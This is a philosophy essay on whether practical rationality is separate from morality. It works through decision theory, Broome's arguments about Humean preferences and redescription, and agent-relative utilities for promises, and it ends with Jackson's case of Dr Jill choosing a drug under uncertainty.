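# Decision theory and moral theory: is practical reason a separate domain from morality?

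## What do decision theory and moral theory each claim to tell us?

Decision theory is the study of how people choose between options and of how a rational person would choose. Mathematicians began it in the seventeenth century by working out what a gamble is worth, and economists and philosophers later extended it to choices of every kind. Moral theory, also known as ethics, is the study of what makes actions right or wrong. Both fields deal with a person choosing among several possible actions, and philosophers have long disputed whether the two apply one standard to her or two. Plato argued in the *Republic* that acting justly always benefits the person who does it, so a sensible person gains nothing by doing wrong. Many later philosophers have disagreed, describing wrongdoers who know exactly what they want and pursue it efficiently.

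Decision theory is a family of theories, as Eggleston points out in *Decision Theory* (2017). Some describe the choices people actually make. Others are prescriptive, meaning that they set standards for choosing well, and moral theory might compete with these. Eggleston observes that philosophers usually keep decision theory and moral theory separate, although most moral theories also concern how to decide and so could be expected to be a branch of prescriptive decision theory. Fairness, individual rights and the golden rule hardly appear in decision theory, which usually starts from a person's pursuit of her own well-being. Even when it starts from something else, it deals mostly with non-moral matters, such as which risks are worth taking.

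### Two cases

In the fire case, a woman walking down a street sees a child she doesn't know trapped in a burning building. She can save the child's life, but will be severely burned if she does, or she can stay on the pavement. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* and derives from a more complicated one by the philosopher Frances Kamm.

In the wallet case, a man finds a wallet in the street. It holds a lot of cash and a card with the owner's address. Nobody saw him pick it up, and nobody will ever trace the money to him. He can return the wallet or keep it.

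What is the right thing to do in each case, and what is the rational thing? Most people think the woman does no wrong if she stays where she is, and does something admirable if she goes in. This judgement depends on how much she would have to sacrifice. If saving the child meant only breaking a promise to meet a friend at a café, she would have to do it. The man who found the wallet has less moral latitude. In an interview on the Boston radio station WBUR (2016), the philosopher Ruth Chang said that a finder has a basic moral obligation to try to return a wallet, though past a certain point further effort goes beyond the call of duty. The wallet has an address inside, so the man is nowhere near that point.

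Judgements about rationality are less settled. If being rational means looking after oneself, the woman would be irrational to run into the fire and the man to give up free money. Few people believe the first claim, but more hesitate over the second.

### Reasons, permission and requirement

Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that the child will otherwise die is a normative reason to enter the building, and the fact that the fire will burn the rescuer is a reason to stay out. Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, separates normative reasons from two other things that people call reasons. If a man snaps at someone after a run of bad nights, his lack of sleep explains the snapping but does not count in favour of it. If he chose to snap because the other person kept tapping a foot,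 the tapping is the consideration he acted on, but it does not count in favour of snapping either. Philosophers who write simply of "a reason" for an action generally mean a normative one.

Portmore defines a normative reason for an action as a fact that will make the action what one ought to do unless something defeats that reason. A reason that is outweighed is still a reason. Portmore imagines that he has promised to meet a student on Friday afternoon but would rather take a nap. He has a reason to nap, but the promise outweighs it. If he cracks a tooth just before the meeting, and missing the dentist would mean hours of agony and thousands of dollars in extra fees, his reason to go to the dentist outweighs the promise.

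An act is permissible if one may do it, and required if it is the only permissible option. Both words are relative to a standard, such as morality, etiquette, or prudence, which concerns a person's own good. Moral reasons bear on what is morally permissible and prudential reasons on what is prudentially permissible, so an act can be permissible by one standard but not by the other. In the fire case, prudence seems to require staying on the pavement, while morality seems to permit either course. In the wallet case, morality requires the man to return the money, while prudence permits him to keep it and perhaps requires him to.

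An act can also have the most reasons behind it without being required. In Portmore's example, he ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day because he has most reason to, but he is obliged only to send a card. He explains that his mother could rightly demand a card and blame him if he sent none, whereas nobody has the right to demand flowers. By the same distinction, someone could say that the woman has most moral reason to save the child but does nothing blameworthy if she stays out.

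### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists start from preferences. A person who compares two options prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how she ranks it and how much risk she would accept for it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard prescription is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

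Eggleston illustrates the calculation with a doctor who faces an outbreak of disease. A conventional antibiotic is certain to eradicate the disease partially. An experimental one has a 30 percent chance of eradicating it completely and a 70 percent chance of changing nothing. Suppose that going from partial to complete eradication would be three times as great an improvement as going from no change to partial eradication. Utilities of 5 for complete eradication, 2 for partial eradication and 1 for no change fit that description, since the gaps are 3 and 1. Then:

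- conventional antibiotic: 1 × 2 = 2
- experimental antibiotic: (0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 1) = 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2

The experimental drug has the higher expected utility. For the utilities, only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter. Eggleston notes that 27, 21 and 19 would work just as well, and with those figures the expected utility is 21.4 for the experimental drug and 21 for the other. The choice also depends on the probabilities, since on these utilities the experimental drug is better only if its chance of success is above 25 percent.

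In this example the numbers stand for how good the outcomes are. Modern decision theorists more often derive them from what a person prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to do this, and Buchak's *Decision Theory* sets out their result. If someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of these axioms is transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Suppose a doctor is indifferent between partial eradication for certain and a one-in-four chance of complete eradication, with no change otherwise. Her indifference shows, without introspection, that the gap in utility between partial and complete eradication is three times the gap between no change and partial eradication. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the method to choices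 in which the probabilities are not given, such as whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. He showed that preferences that meet certain conditions determine both the person's utilities and her degrees of belief.

Savage took an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, and people care about much besides themselves, so utility is not a measure of selfishness. Suppose, to vary the fire case, that the rescue might fail, leaving the child dead and the rescuer burned. A woman who cares greatly about the child might have a utility of 10 for saving the child and suffering burns, 2 for staying unhurt while the child dies, and 0 for a failed rescue. She maximises expected utility by going in whenever the chance of success is above one in five. Another passer-by might have the same utilities, except that he puts only 1 on a successful rescue that leaves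 him burned. He maximises expected utility by staying out, however likely the rescue is to succeed.

Real finders of wallets also seem to want more than money. The University of Michigan reported on a field experiment in 40 countries. In nearly all of them, people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it held more cash, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. According to the University of Zurich, the researchers examined the finder's gain, the effort of contacting the owner, the finder's concern for the owner, and his wish to keep seeing himself as honest. A decision theorist can include all of these in a utility function, but one who assumed that utility meant cash would have predicted the behaviour badly.

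### The two meanings of "practical reason"

The passer-by who would let the child die has coherent preferences, but someone might still call him irrational because he cares too little about the child. This disagreement reflects an ambiguity in the word "reason", which Broome's *Practical reason* traces to grammar. In one sense, "reason" names a property that people have to varying degrees, and means the same as "rationality". In the other, it belongs with "a reason" and "reasons", and a noisy restaurant gives us reason to avoid it much as a lamp gives light. "Practical reason" can therefore mean the part of rationality that concerns action, or everything that our reasons require of us in action. Broome calls the latter normativity, and lists morality, prudence and the law among the sources of these reasons. What all of someone's reasons together require is what she ought to do in the final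 sense, or *ought simpliciter*, though some philosophers deny that there is any such thing.

Broome argues that the two meanings refer to different properties. A person's rationality depends only on her mind, so if two people's minds are alike in every other respect, they are equally rational. But whether a person does as she ought often depends on the world outside her mind, so being rational cannot be the same as doing as one ought.

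He supports the argument with two examples. In the first, someone intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin. The glass holds gin in one version and petrol in the other, but her mind is the same in both, because someone takes the glass away before she can notice any difference. She is equally rational in both versions, but she intends something she ought not to only in the petrol version. In the second, a man ought to insure his house, believes that he ought to, fills in the form and pays the premium, but overlooks a clause in the small print that excludes houses with cedar roofs. He has insured his house as he ought if the roof is slate, but not if it is cedar. His mind is the same in both cases, since the house never burns down and he never learns of the failure if there was one.

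One way to resist is to tie reasons more closely to the mind. Benjamin Kiesewetter, for example, holds that a fact can be a reason for someone only if it is part of her evidence. Broome replies that even if what a person ought to do depended on her mind alone, whether she does it would not. The man with the cedar roof ought to insure his house, but intending to insure it is not enough. Errol Lord instead denies that rationality depends only on the mind. In his version of the first example, a card on the counter identifies what is in the glass, and he holds that a person who drinks the petrol without reading the card is irrational. Broome answers that if ignoring the card is irrational, it is just as irrational when the glass turns out to hold gin.

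A Kantian might reply that Reason with a capital letter is an external source of requirements, like the law, and that its requirements can reach beyond the mind. Broome grants that this notion is possible, but thinks it very distant from the rationality that people possess. If someone gives money in the street to an honest-looking collector who is really raising funds for terrorists, Reason may forbid the gift, but the giver is no less rational than if the collector had been genuine.

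The argument is strong against the view that being rational is simply doing what one ought to do. It gives less support to the view that rationality is only coherence among one's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a more modest position, on which a rational person responds to the reasons her evidence makes available. On that view, the woman with the petrol does nothing irrational, because she could not have known, but someone who ignores a reason her evidence makes available acts irrationally.

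Two conceptions of rationality have dominated the recent literature, according to Kiesewetter's *Review of Fitting Things Together*. Coherence rationality is consistency among a person's own beliefs, preferences and intentions, whatever their content. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do so, and does not intend to get on it is incoherent, whether or not the groceries are worth having. Reasons-responsive rationality is choosing in accordance with the reasons one has. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse may be coherent, but we call him irrational because there are strong reasons against the bet. Philosophers often call the first conception structural rationality and the second substantive rationality. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that coherence cannot be a matter of responding to reasons of any kind.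 Others try to reduce one conception to the other, and some, including Broome, use "rational" only for coherence.

A person can become coherent by forming a terrible intention, as an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall shows. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo is incoherent, and could become coherent either by intending to use a cleaver or by giving up the murder. Coherence alone does not favour either option. Expected utility theory, on its most common reading, is also a theory of coherence. Buchak compares its axioms to the rules of logic, which determine whether beliefs are consistent regardless of what they are about. The axioms likewise determine whether preferences are consistent, but not whether they are reasonable.

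### The coherent thief

Suppose that the man with the wallet cares about money, cares very little about strangers, and is not troubled by the thought of being a thief. He believes, correctly, that nobody will find out. He keeps the cash, and his beliefs, preferences and intentions all fit together, so the standard of coherence gives no grounds to criticise him. The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that a man who rejects morality can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". A second finder also keeps the money, but believes that he ought to return it. He does the same thing to the owner as the first man, but Broome would count him as irrational, because rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do.

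The coherent thief may fare worse by the standard of reasons. Portmore replies to Foot that consistent attitudes do not show that a person has responded properly to his reasons. The money belongs to somebody else, who will miss it, and that looks like a reason to return it whether or not the thief cares. Unlike the woman with the petrol, he cannot plead ignorance, because he has read the owner's name and address. But to show that he is irrational, one would have to establish that his reason to return the money holds whatever he wants and is weighty enough to rule out keeping it. Even philosophers who accept such reasons disagree about their weight. In *Brute rationality*, Gert (2004) holds that reasons can justify an act without requiring it, so both the fire rescue and staying out may be rational. He also holds that much selfish and immoral conduct is rationally permissible.

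So the question whether practical reason is a separate domain from morality means different things depending on the sense of "rational". If rationality is coherence, the question is whether consistency among a person's own aims could ever forbid him to keep the wallet. An argument for this could start only from what he wants and believes and some rules for fitting these together. Such an argument would be hard for him to dismiss, because it would rest on his own aims. If rationality is responsiveness to reasons, the argument can also start from moral considerations. That makes it much easier to conclude that the thief is irrational, but he can reject the argument at its first step by denying that the owner's loss is a reason for him at all.

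Philosophers have given four main answers:

- Morality derives from rationality. People who start with ordinary, non-moral aims would accept moral limits on their conduct if they chose rationally.
- Rationality contains morality. Anyone who acts for reasons at all has already taken on moral commitments, whatever else she wants.
- The two are separate, but an overall verdict ranks them. When morality and self-interest conflict, there is still a fact about what one ought to do, all things considered.
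- The two are separate and nothing ranks them. The thief ought morally to return the wallet and ought prudentially to keep it, and there is no further fact about what he ought to do.

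## Can decision theory stay silent about what is worth wanting?

The thief who keeps the wallet breaks no rule of consistency, so many philosophers conclude that he is not irrational. Their view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's own finger. Hume allowed that a preference can rest on a false judgement, as when someone reaches for a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin, but he held that even then the judgement is at fault, not the preference.

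Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two versions of the Humean view. An extreme Humean believes that no preferences are irrational, alone or in combination. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks that some preferences cannot rationally be held together. She accepts two kinds of constraint. The first connects means with ends. If you prefer the result of act A to the result of act B, and don't care about the acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The second is consistency, for which she relies on the axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity.

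If the moderate Humean is right, decision theory and moral theory have separate jobs. Decision theorists work out how a person's preferences must fit together, and moral philosophers can argue about which preferences she should have. James Dreier defended a view of this kind in *Rational preference* (1996), where he asked what "utility" must mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. An economist who only wants to forecast what a company will do can let it mean profit, but a theory of rationality needs something broader. Dreier held that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those preferences are rational depends on the person's other preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) points out that this position has no standard of rationality except consistency, so it is empty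 if the consistency rules turn out to forbid nothing.

### Maurice's holiday

Broome argues that the rules do turn out to forbid nothing, unless we add a claim about what is worth caring about. His example is a traveller called Maurice, who considers his options two at a time:

- He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him.
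- He prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could climb.

Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, and he sees nothing cowardly in that choice because visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do. He also prefers home to Rome and the mountains to home, so his preferences violate transitivity. But his explanation makes sense, and it is hard to call him irrational.

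Maurice can defend himself by describing his options more fully. Staying home after refusing the mountains makes him a coward, and staying home after refusing Rome does not, so he can count these as two different outcomes. His ranking then has four places:

home after refusing Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing the mountains

If the outcomes are described more finely, none appears twice, so there is no circle. Philosophers call this reindividuation, or redescription, and it often seems right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for her friend. She picks a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, a small apple over a big one. A sensible description of her choices would distinguish taking the big apple and leaving her friend the small one from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

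But anyone can make the same move. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". She then ranks the first above B, B above C, and C above the second. This works whatever A, B and C are, so it removes every circular preference, and transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

Transitivity has content only if we disallow some redescriptions, and Broome proposes two ways of doing so. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but to require people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Suppose that refusing the mountains is not cowardly, and that nothing else of importance separates Maurice's two ways of staying home. Under the first rule they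 are the same outcome, and his preferences are circular again. Under the second they are different outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them, and he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom. He is irrational on either rule. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, however, he may be rational.

Moderate Humeans cannot accept either rule, because each implies that a particular preference between two outcomes is irrational whatever else the person prefers. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out this argument in seven steps. The dispute is mostly about the sixth, the claim that moderate Humeans must reject both ways of limiting redescription.

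Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the thief is irrational. Broome's rules only forbid caring about differences that don't matter, so they allow the thief to ignore one that does, the difference between money he has earned and money that belongs to someone else. But if the argument succeeds, the Humean can no longer dismiss the thief's critics by saying that judgements about what is worth wanting have no place in a theory of rationality, since she needs such a judgement herself.

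### Can the Humean keep transitivity?

Dreier replied on the Humean's behalf that Maurice can have preferences between options he could never choose between. One such pair is mountaineering and staying home after refusing Rome, because if he stayed home when he could go mountaineering, he would be refusing mountaineering instead. Maurice can still imagine the comparison, and Dreier calls the resulting attitude a non-practical preference. Maurice prefers staying home after refusing Rome to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also prefer staying home after refusing Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer home to the mountains when staying home would not be cowardly. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences without Dreier having to say what Maurice should care about.

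Mamou doubts that this test picks out the right people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she need not prefer staying home, having refused Rome, to going to the mountains. Dreier could answer that in her case Rome should be split into two options, and that the test should use her own description of the options. Mamou objects that people would then have to work through a great many impossible choices to show that they were rational.

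Filipović raises a different objection with the example of an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If Herb also has the matching non-practical preferences, he passes Dreier's test, but Filipović thinks his preferences are still just as circular.

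A Humean has a fair answer to this. If Herb cares only about the return, he breaks the rule about means and ends, because the return on Fiat shares does not depend on which other shares his broker mentioned. If he also cares about the pairings for their own sake, he begins to look eccentric rather than irrational. But Dreier's defence still has a problem, because the test restricts only preferences that nobody could ever act on. Broome had already granted that a moderate Humean could retreat to this position. The penalty, he said, is that she has to accept that rationality permits any pattern of practical preferences. Her theory can still be used to judge a person's state of mind, which is all that Broome himself takes rationality to concern, but it gives very little guidance about what to choose.

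Mamou instead denies that redescription is part of decision theory. He relies on Savage's requirement that the description of a decision problem include everything relevant to the agent. A textbook bet on the colour of a ball can be described by sums of money alone only if you don't also enjoy looking at red balls. On this view Maurice has to settle on one description. If "home, Rome, mountains" covers everything he cares about, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, that description was wrong. Deciding which description is correct is a task for a separate theory of how to represent decisions. So the moderate Humean, as a decision theorist, neither allows nor forbids redescription, and the sixth step of the argument fails.

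His comparison with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why the separate theory matters. They asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes in terms of deaths, as 400 for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600, most preferred the gamble. Decision theorists usually call this pattern inconsistent. In doing so, they assume that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, which no axiom of consistency establishes.

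This reply moves Broome's problem to an earlier stage, where someone chooses how to describe the outcomes, and Mamou concedes that a Humean might still lose the argument there. If the agent's own interests decide what is relevant, then, as Filipović argues, hardly anyone will count as violating transitivity, because a person who ranks an outcome differently depending on the alternatives usually has some reason for doing so, and that reason can be included in the description. If some of her interests don't count, somebody has to say which, and that is a judgement about what she may rationally care about. Either way, the moderate Humean doesn't get the theory she wanted, one that is neither empty nor judgemental.

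She could try to avoid the problem by showing that intransitive people come to harm. The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for the mountains. A dealer offers to exchange it for a trip to Rome for £10, and Maurice agrees, since he prefers Rome. He pays another £10 to give up Rome and stay home. The dealer then offers him the mountains again, and Maurice pays a third £10 to avoid being a coward. He is back where he started and £30 poorer. Broome regards this as sharp practice, comparable to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the dealer's last offer turns a pleasant stay at home into a cowardly one. Filipović replies that the dealer uses only Maurice's own preferences. More importantly, the dealer trades in tickets, so it doesn't help Maurice that his preferences are transitive over more finely described outcomes. The money pump can support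 transitivity only for outcomes described roughly, as things people buy and sell, and for those outcomes Maurice is a counterexample. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had been pumped for money.

His own solution is to describe outcomes roughly and give up transitivity as a universal rule. Where different considerations matter in different comparisons, a person may have circular preferences and take the first option she finds acceptable, which keeps her out of the money pump. Whether a method is rational depends on how accurate and efficient it is, and how few resources it uses, in the setting in question. This solution avoids the endless splitting of outcomes, but it does not restore a theory that is neutral about what matters. Filipović allows that $100 stolen is a different outcome from $100 received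 as a gift, even on a rough description. That seems right, but a decision theorist who agrees has already judged that how the money was obtained can matter.

Besides the problem of redescription, the Humean has to explain what kind of attitude a preference is. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood considers whether it is a liking, a choice, or a judgement that one thing is better than another. These can differ. For example, a man under doctor's orders may like cream in his coffee but choose to drink it black. It is easy to see why judgements of betterness should be transitive, but much harder to see why likings should be, since someone might enjoy A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A without making any mistake. Wedgwood argues that rational preferences obey the axioms only if they are understood as value judgements, and that rational choice then aims at expected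 goodness, which is not a Humean conclusion. A review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes a related option, which is to drop preferences and apply the theory directly to facts about which outcomes are better. According to Bermúdez, such a theory could assess choices but not guide them, because people cannot use those facts in their reasoning.

### Putting a promise into the utilities

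Redescription is a problem for the Humean, but it helps moral philosophers who want to use decision theory. Many of them are deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Consequentialists believe roughly that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Expected utility theory looks consequentialist, since it ranks acts by their outcomes. But Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, notes that an outcome in decision theory is a full description of the world, including its history, and so includes your having performed the act. An outcome can therefore include someone's having broken a promise, just as Maurice's can include his having refused the mountains.

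Suppose that Ann has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Ben and Carol have made equally serious promises to other people, but their car has broken down. If Ann drives them, both will keep their promises and she will break hers. If she helps her friend, she will keep her promise and they will break theirs. Nothing else is at stake. A consequentialist who gives every broken promise a utility of −1 gets:

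- Ann helps her friend: 2 × (−1) = −2
- Ann drives Ben and Carol: −1

Ann should break her promise, on this calculation. Most deontologists would say that she should keep it, because her own promises are her responsibility in a way that other people's are not. To represent this, we give Ann a utility function that counts her own broken promises at −5 and everyone else's at −1:

- Ann helps her friend: 2 × (−1) = −2
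- Ann drives Ben and Carol: −5

Now she should help her friend. Philosophers call these utilities agent-relative because the numbers depend on whose choice we are evaluating. If Ben's utility function assigns −5 to his own broken promise and −1 to each of the others', his total is −6 when Ann helps her friend and −1 when she drives them. Ann and Ben assign different numbers to the same events, and neither is inconsistent.

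With a weight of five, Ann should break her promise if that would enable six other people to keep theirs, since −5 is better than −6. If keeping her promise on Saturday would lead her to break two of her own promises the following week, keeping it has a utility of −10 and breaking it −5, so she should break it. A deontologist who thinks she should still keep Saturday's promise must make the utilities relative to time as well, for instance by counting a promise broken now at −15. Each new judgement requires another adjustment, but the adjustments are possible, and Ann still maximises utility.

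### Prohibitions and permissions that do not fit

Some moral views, such as those with absolute prohibitions, are hard to represent this way, because a duty with a weight of −5 gives way when enough is at stake. Absolute prohibitions also conflict with an axiom called continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity implies that if the probability of C is small enough, she prefers a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain. So however bad C is, she would accept some chance of it for the sake of A.

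Take a person who believes that she must never kill an innocent human being, whatever the benefit. She can do nothing, with a utility of 0, or she can do something that will certainly save her a morning's work, which is worth 1, but carries a tiny risk that she will kill someone. If we set the killing at −1,000,000 and the risk at one in ten million, then the expected utility of the risky option is:

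1 − (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000) = 0.9

She should take the risk. If this seems too lax, we can lower the utility of killing to −1,000,000,000. The expected utility of the risky option is then −99, and she should refuse. But if the risk falls to one in ten billion, the expected utility is 0.9 again. For any finite utility we assign to killing, there is a probability above zero at which a morning's work outweighs the risk. If someone would refuse at every probability above zero, no finite utility represents her preferences.

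Giving killing a utility of minus infinity does not help. Any option with any chance of killing then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a one-in-ten-billion risk is as bad as a 99 percent risk. She could instead rank options first by the probability of killing and use other benefits only to break ties. Her preferences would then be complete and transitive, but they would still violate continuity, and no single scale of numbers could represent them.

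Everyday risk-taking is a reason to keep the Continuity axiom rather than the prohibition. Lazar remarks that many of us drive to the shops for chocolate, knowing that we impose a small risk of serious harm on the people we pass. A person who refused all such risks could hardly leave the house. A defender of the prohibition can reply that it concerns killing on purpose, and that an accident on the way to the shops is a different outcome. This reply, which again redescribes the outcomes, deals with driving but not with a small chance that a person will later be tempted to kill someone on purpose. How much risk of doing wrong a person may take is a general question about choice under uncertainty.

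The same difficulty affects less dramatic priorities. *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* (Wedgwood 2023) combines expected value with a moral theory based on the virtues. Suppose such a theory gives each virtue a weight and adds up the results. Imagine a judge who speaks more eloquently when he announces guilty verdicts. If eloquence has any weight, enough of it could compensate for a slight injustice. Many people would say that no amount of eloquence should outweigh any injustice.

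Permissions cause a different problem. Lazar has the last ticket for the last performance of a play, and a friend would enjoy it somewhat more than he would. Giving her the ticket would be generous, but he may keep it. Suppose her pleasure would be 6 and his 5. If utility is total pleasure, he must give the ticket away. If his own pleasure counts double, keeping it scores 10 and giving it away scores 6, so he must keep it and the generous act is wrong. Both acts are permissible only if his pleasure has a weight of exactly 1.2. Even then, he would have to give up the ticket if her pleasure rose from 6 to 6.1, whereas a real permission would survive such a small change.

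One repair is to use many utility functions instead of one. Decision theorists already do this for people whose preferences are incomplete. On the resulting rule, which Wedgwood describes, an option is rational to choose if at least one of the person's utility functions ranks it highest. Suppose morality lets a person give his own pleasure any weight from 1 to 3. Keeping the ticket is best when the weight is above 1.2, and giving it away is best when the weight is below 1.2, so both are permissible. If the friend's pleasure would be 16, giving the ticket away is best at every allowed weight, so it becomes a duty. Throwing the ticket in the bin is never permissible. The rule handles this case well, but it abandons the idea that a single ranking determines what to do. Other philosophers explain such permissions by distinguishing two kinds of strength that reasons can have.

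According to *What Would Lewis Do?*, a paper on the philosopher David Lewis, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider these problems very serious for moral theories other than consequentialism, while other philosophers are less worried. The problems affect many philosophers, because something like standard decision theory has wide support as a model of rational choice, but fewer than 24 percent of professional philosophers surveyed in 2009 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

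Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) take a more relaxed view in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*. They found that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but has more difficulty with some variations. They concluded that it is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily ethically neutral either. Lazar thinks they still leave out permissions to do less than the best. Whether decision theory is neutral bears on whether rationality and morality are separate. If rationality requires continuity, then anyone who accepts an absolute prohibition on risking certain wrongs is irrational, and a theory of consistency has settled a moral dispute. If continuity is only a convenient assumption for measuring preferences with numbers, accepting the prohibition can be rational, but expected utility theory is not a complete account of how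 a rational person may choose.

### What the numbers leave out

Rational people maximise utility, and Ann's duty to keep her promise fits into a utility function, but it does not follow that rationality requires her to keep it. We, not the axioms, chose the figure of −5, to match a moral judgement we had already made. The thief from the wallet case has a utility function that gives a large number to the cash and nothing to the owner, and he maximises it just as successfully. If Ann came to care as little about her promises as he does about property, she would maximise utility by breaking them.

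The argument also uses "utility" in two senses. For a Humean, utility measures what a person prefers. Lazar uses it for an outcome's level of normative support, which is roughly how strongly the reasons favour it. Ann's −5 is a utility in Lazar's sense, but it is a utility in the Humean's sense only if she happens to care about her promises as much as she should. The axioms may be the same in both cases, but they apply to preferences in one and to normative support in the other.

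Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, makes a similar distinction between the form of economic theory and its substance. He recommends that moral philosophers borrow the formal methods, which describe how the goodness of different things combines, but not the substantive idea that whatever a person prefers is better for her. One of his examples is a valley that is certain to flood, with equal numbers of farmers on each side of the river. If the government builds flood defences, everyone will be modestly prosperous. If it does not, the river will ruin the farmers on one side, and those on the other will get rich. Suppose ruin has a utility of 0, modest prosperity 8 and wealth 10. The farmers are all optimists, and each thinks she has a 90 percent chance of escaping the flood. Each therefore gives the risky option an expected utility of 9 and opposes the defences. But without the defences,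 the average utility will be 5 instead of 8. The farmers unanimously prefer the worse option, though none of them is inconsistent. Broome is inclined to think that the government should respect their wishes anyway, though he does not think this makes the option any better.

Colyvan, Cox and Steele also ask whether the model loses the motives of people who accept the moral theory, even where the numbers lead to the right verdict. Ann would probably say that she is helping her friend because she promised to. The utility function represents her as avoiding an outcome in which she has broken a promise, which makes it sound as if she were mainly concerned with her own record. This is a serious objection if the numbers are meant to explain why she should make her choices, but not if they are only meant to summarise them.

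Nida-Rümelin, in *Rationality and morality*, thinks it is a mistake to assume that there are two sets of norms to reconcile. On the usual picture, whether an act is rational depends on the wishes of the person who does it, morality has a separate theory, and one must weigh the two against each other when they conflict. A strict universalist gives morality priority, and a radical particularist favours rationality. Nida-Rümelin argues that there can be only one normative theory, so the conflict is imaginary. Elsewhere he proposes to keep the framework of decision theory but to read it as a theory of coherence, not of producing good consequences. Someone may act because of a promise or because of her role as a teacher or a judge, and a full description of what she does includes that reason. If her preferences are coherent, she will maximise utility, though she need not be trying to maximise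 anything.

This reading suits Ann better than the alternatives because it lets her act directly on her promise, without implying that she is less rational whenever she puts a promise ahead of her own goals. The thief is harder for Nida-Rümelin to account for, because the thief's preferences are coherent too. If there is only one normative theory, it must either justify what the thief does or include a reason for him to return the wallet that does not come from the coherence of his own attitudes.

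## When the outcome is uncertain, does morality or rationality say what to do?

Ann knew what would happen if she kept her promise, and the thief knew that nobody would catch him. People rarely know this much when they choose. Moral philosophers who discuss uncertain choices often borrow the rule of maximising expected value from decision theory. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, except that "value" measures how morally good or bad an outcome is, regardless of what the person choosing wants.

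This rule for choosing under uncertainty may be a principle of rationality, in which case moral theory supplies the values and a neutral theory of choice determines what to do given those values. Or it may be a moral principle about which risks a person may take, in which case a moral theory without it is incomplete.

### Dr Jill's patient

Most of the debate concerns one example. Donald Regan devised its structure in 1980, Frank Jackson turned it into a story about a doctor in 1991, and Michael Zimmerman added numbers. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) uses Zimmerman's version. Jill's patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint that will be permanent without treatment. Drug B would cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell from her evidence which is which.

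| Option | Value if A is the cure (50%) | Value if C is the cure (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of A is (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25, and C's is the same. Jill can be certain that B is not the best treatment, because whichever drug is the cure would be better. Yet nearly everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would prescribe B. Simpler rules would not lead her to B. She cannot follow "do what is best", because she doesn't know what is best. If she followed "do what is most likely to be best", she would rule out B, which has no chance of being best, and have to pick between two drugs that are each as likely to kill as to cure.

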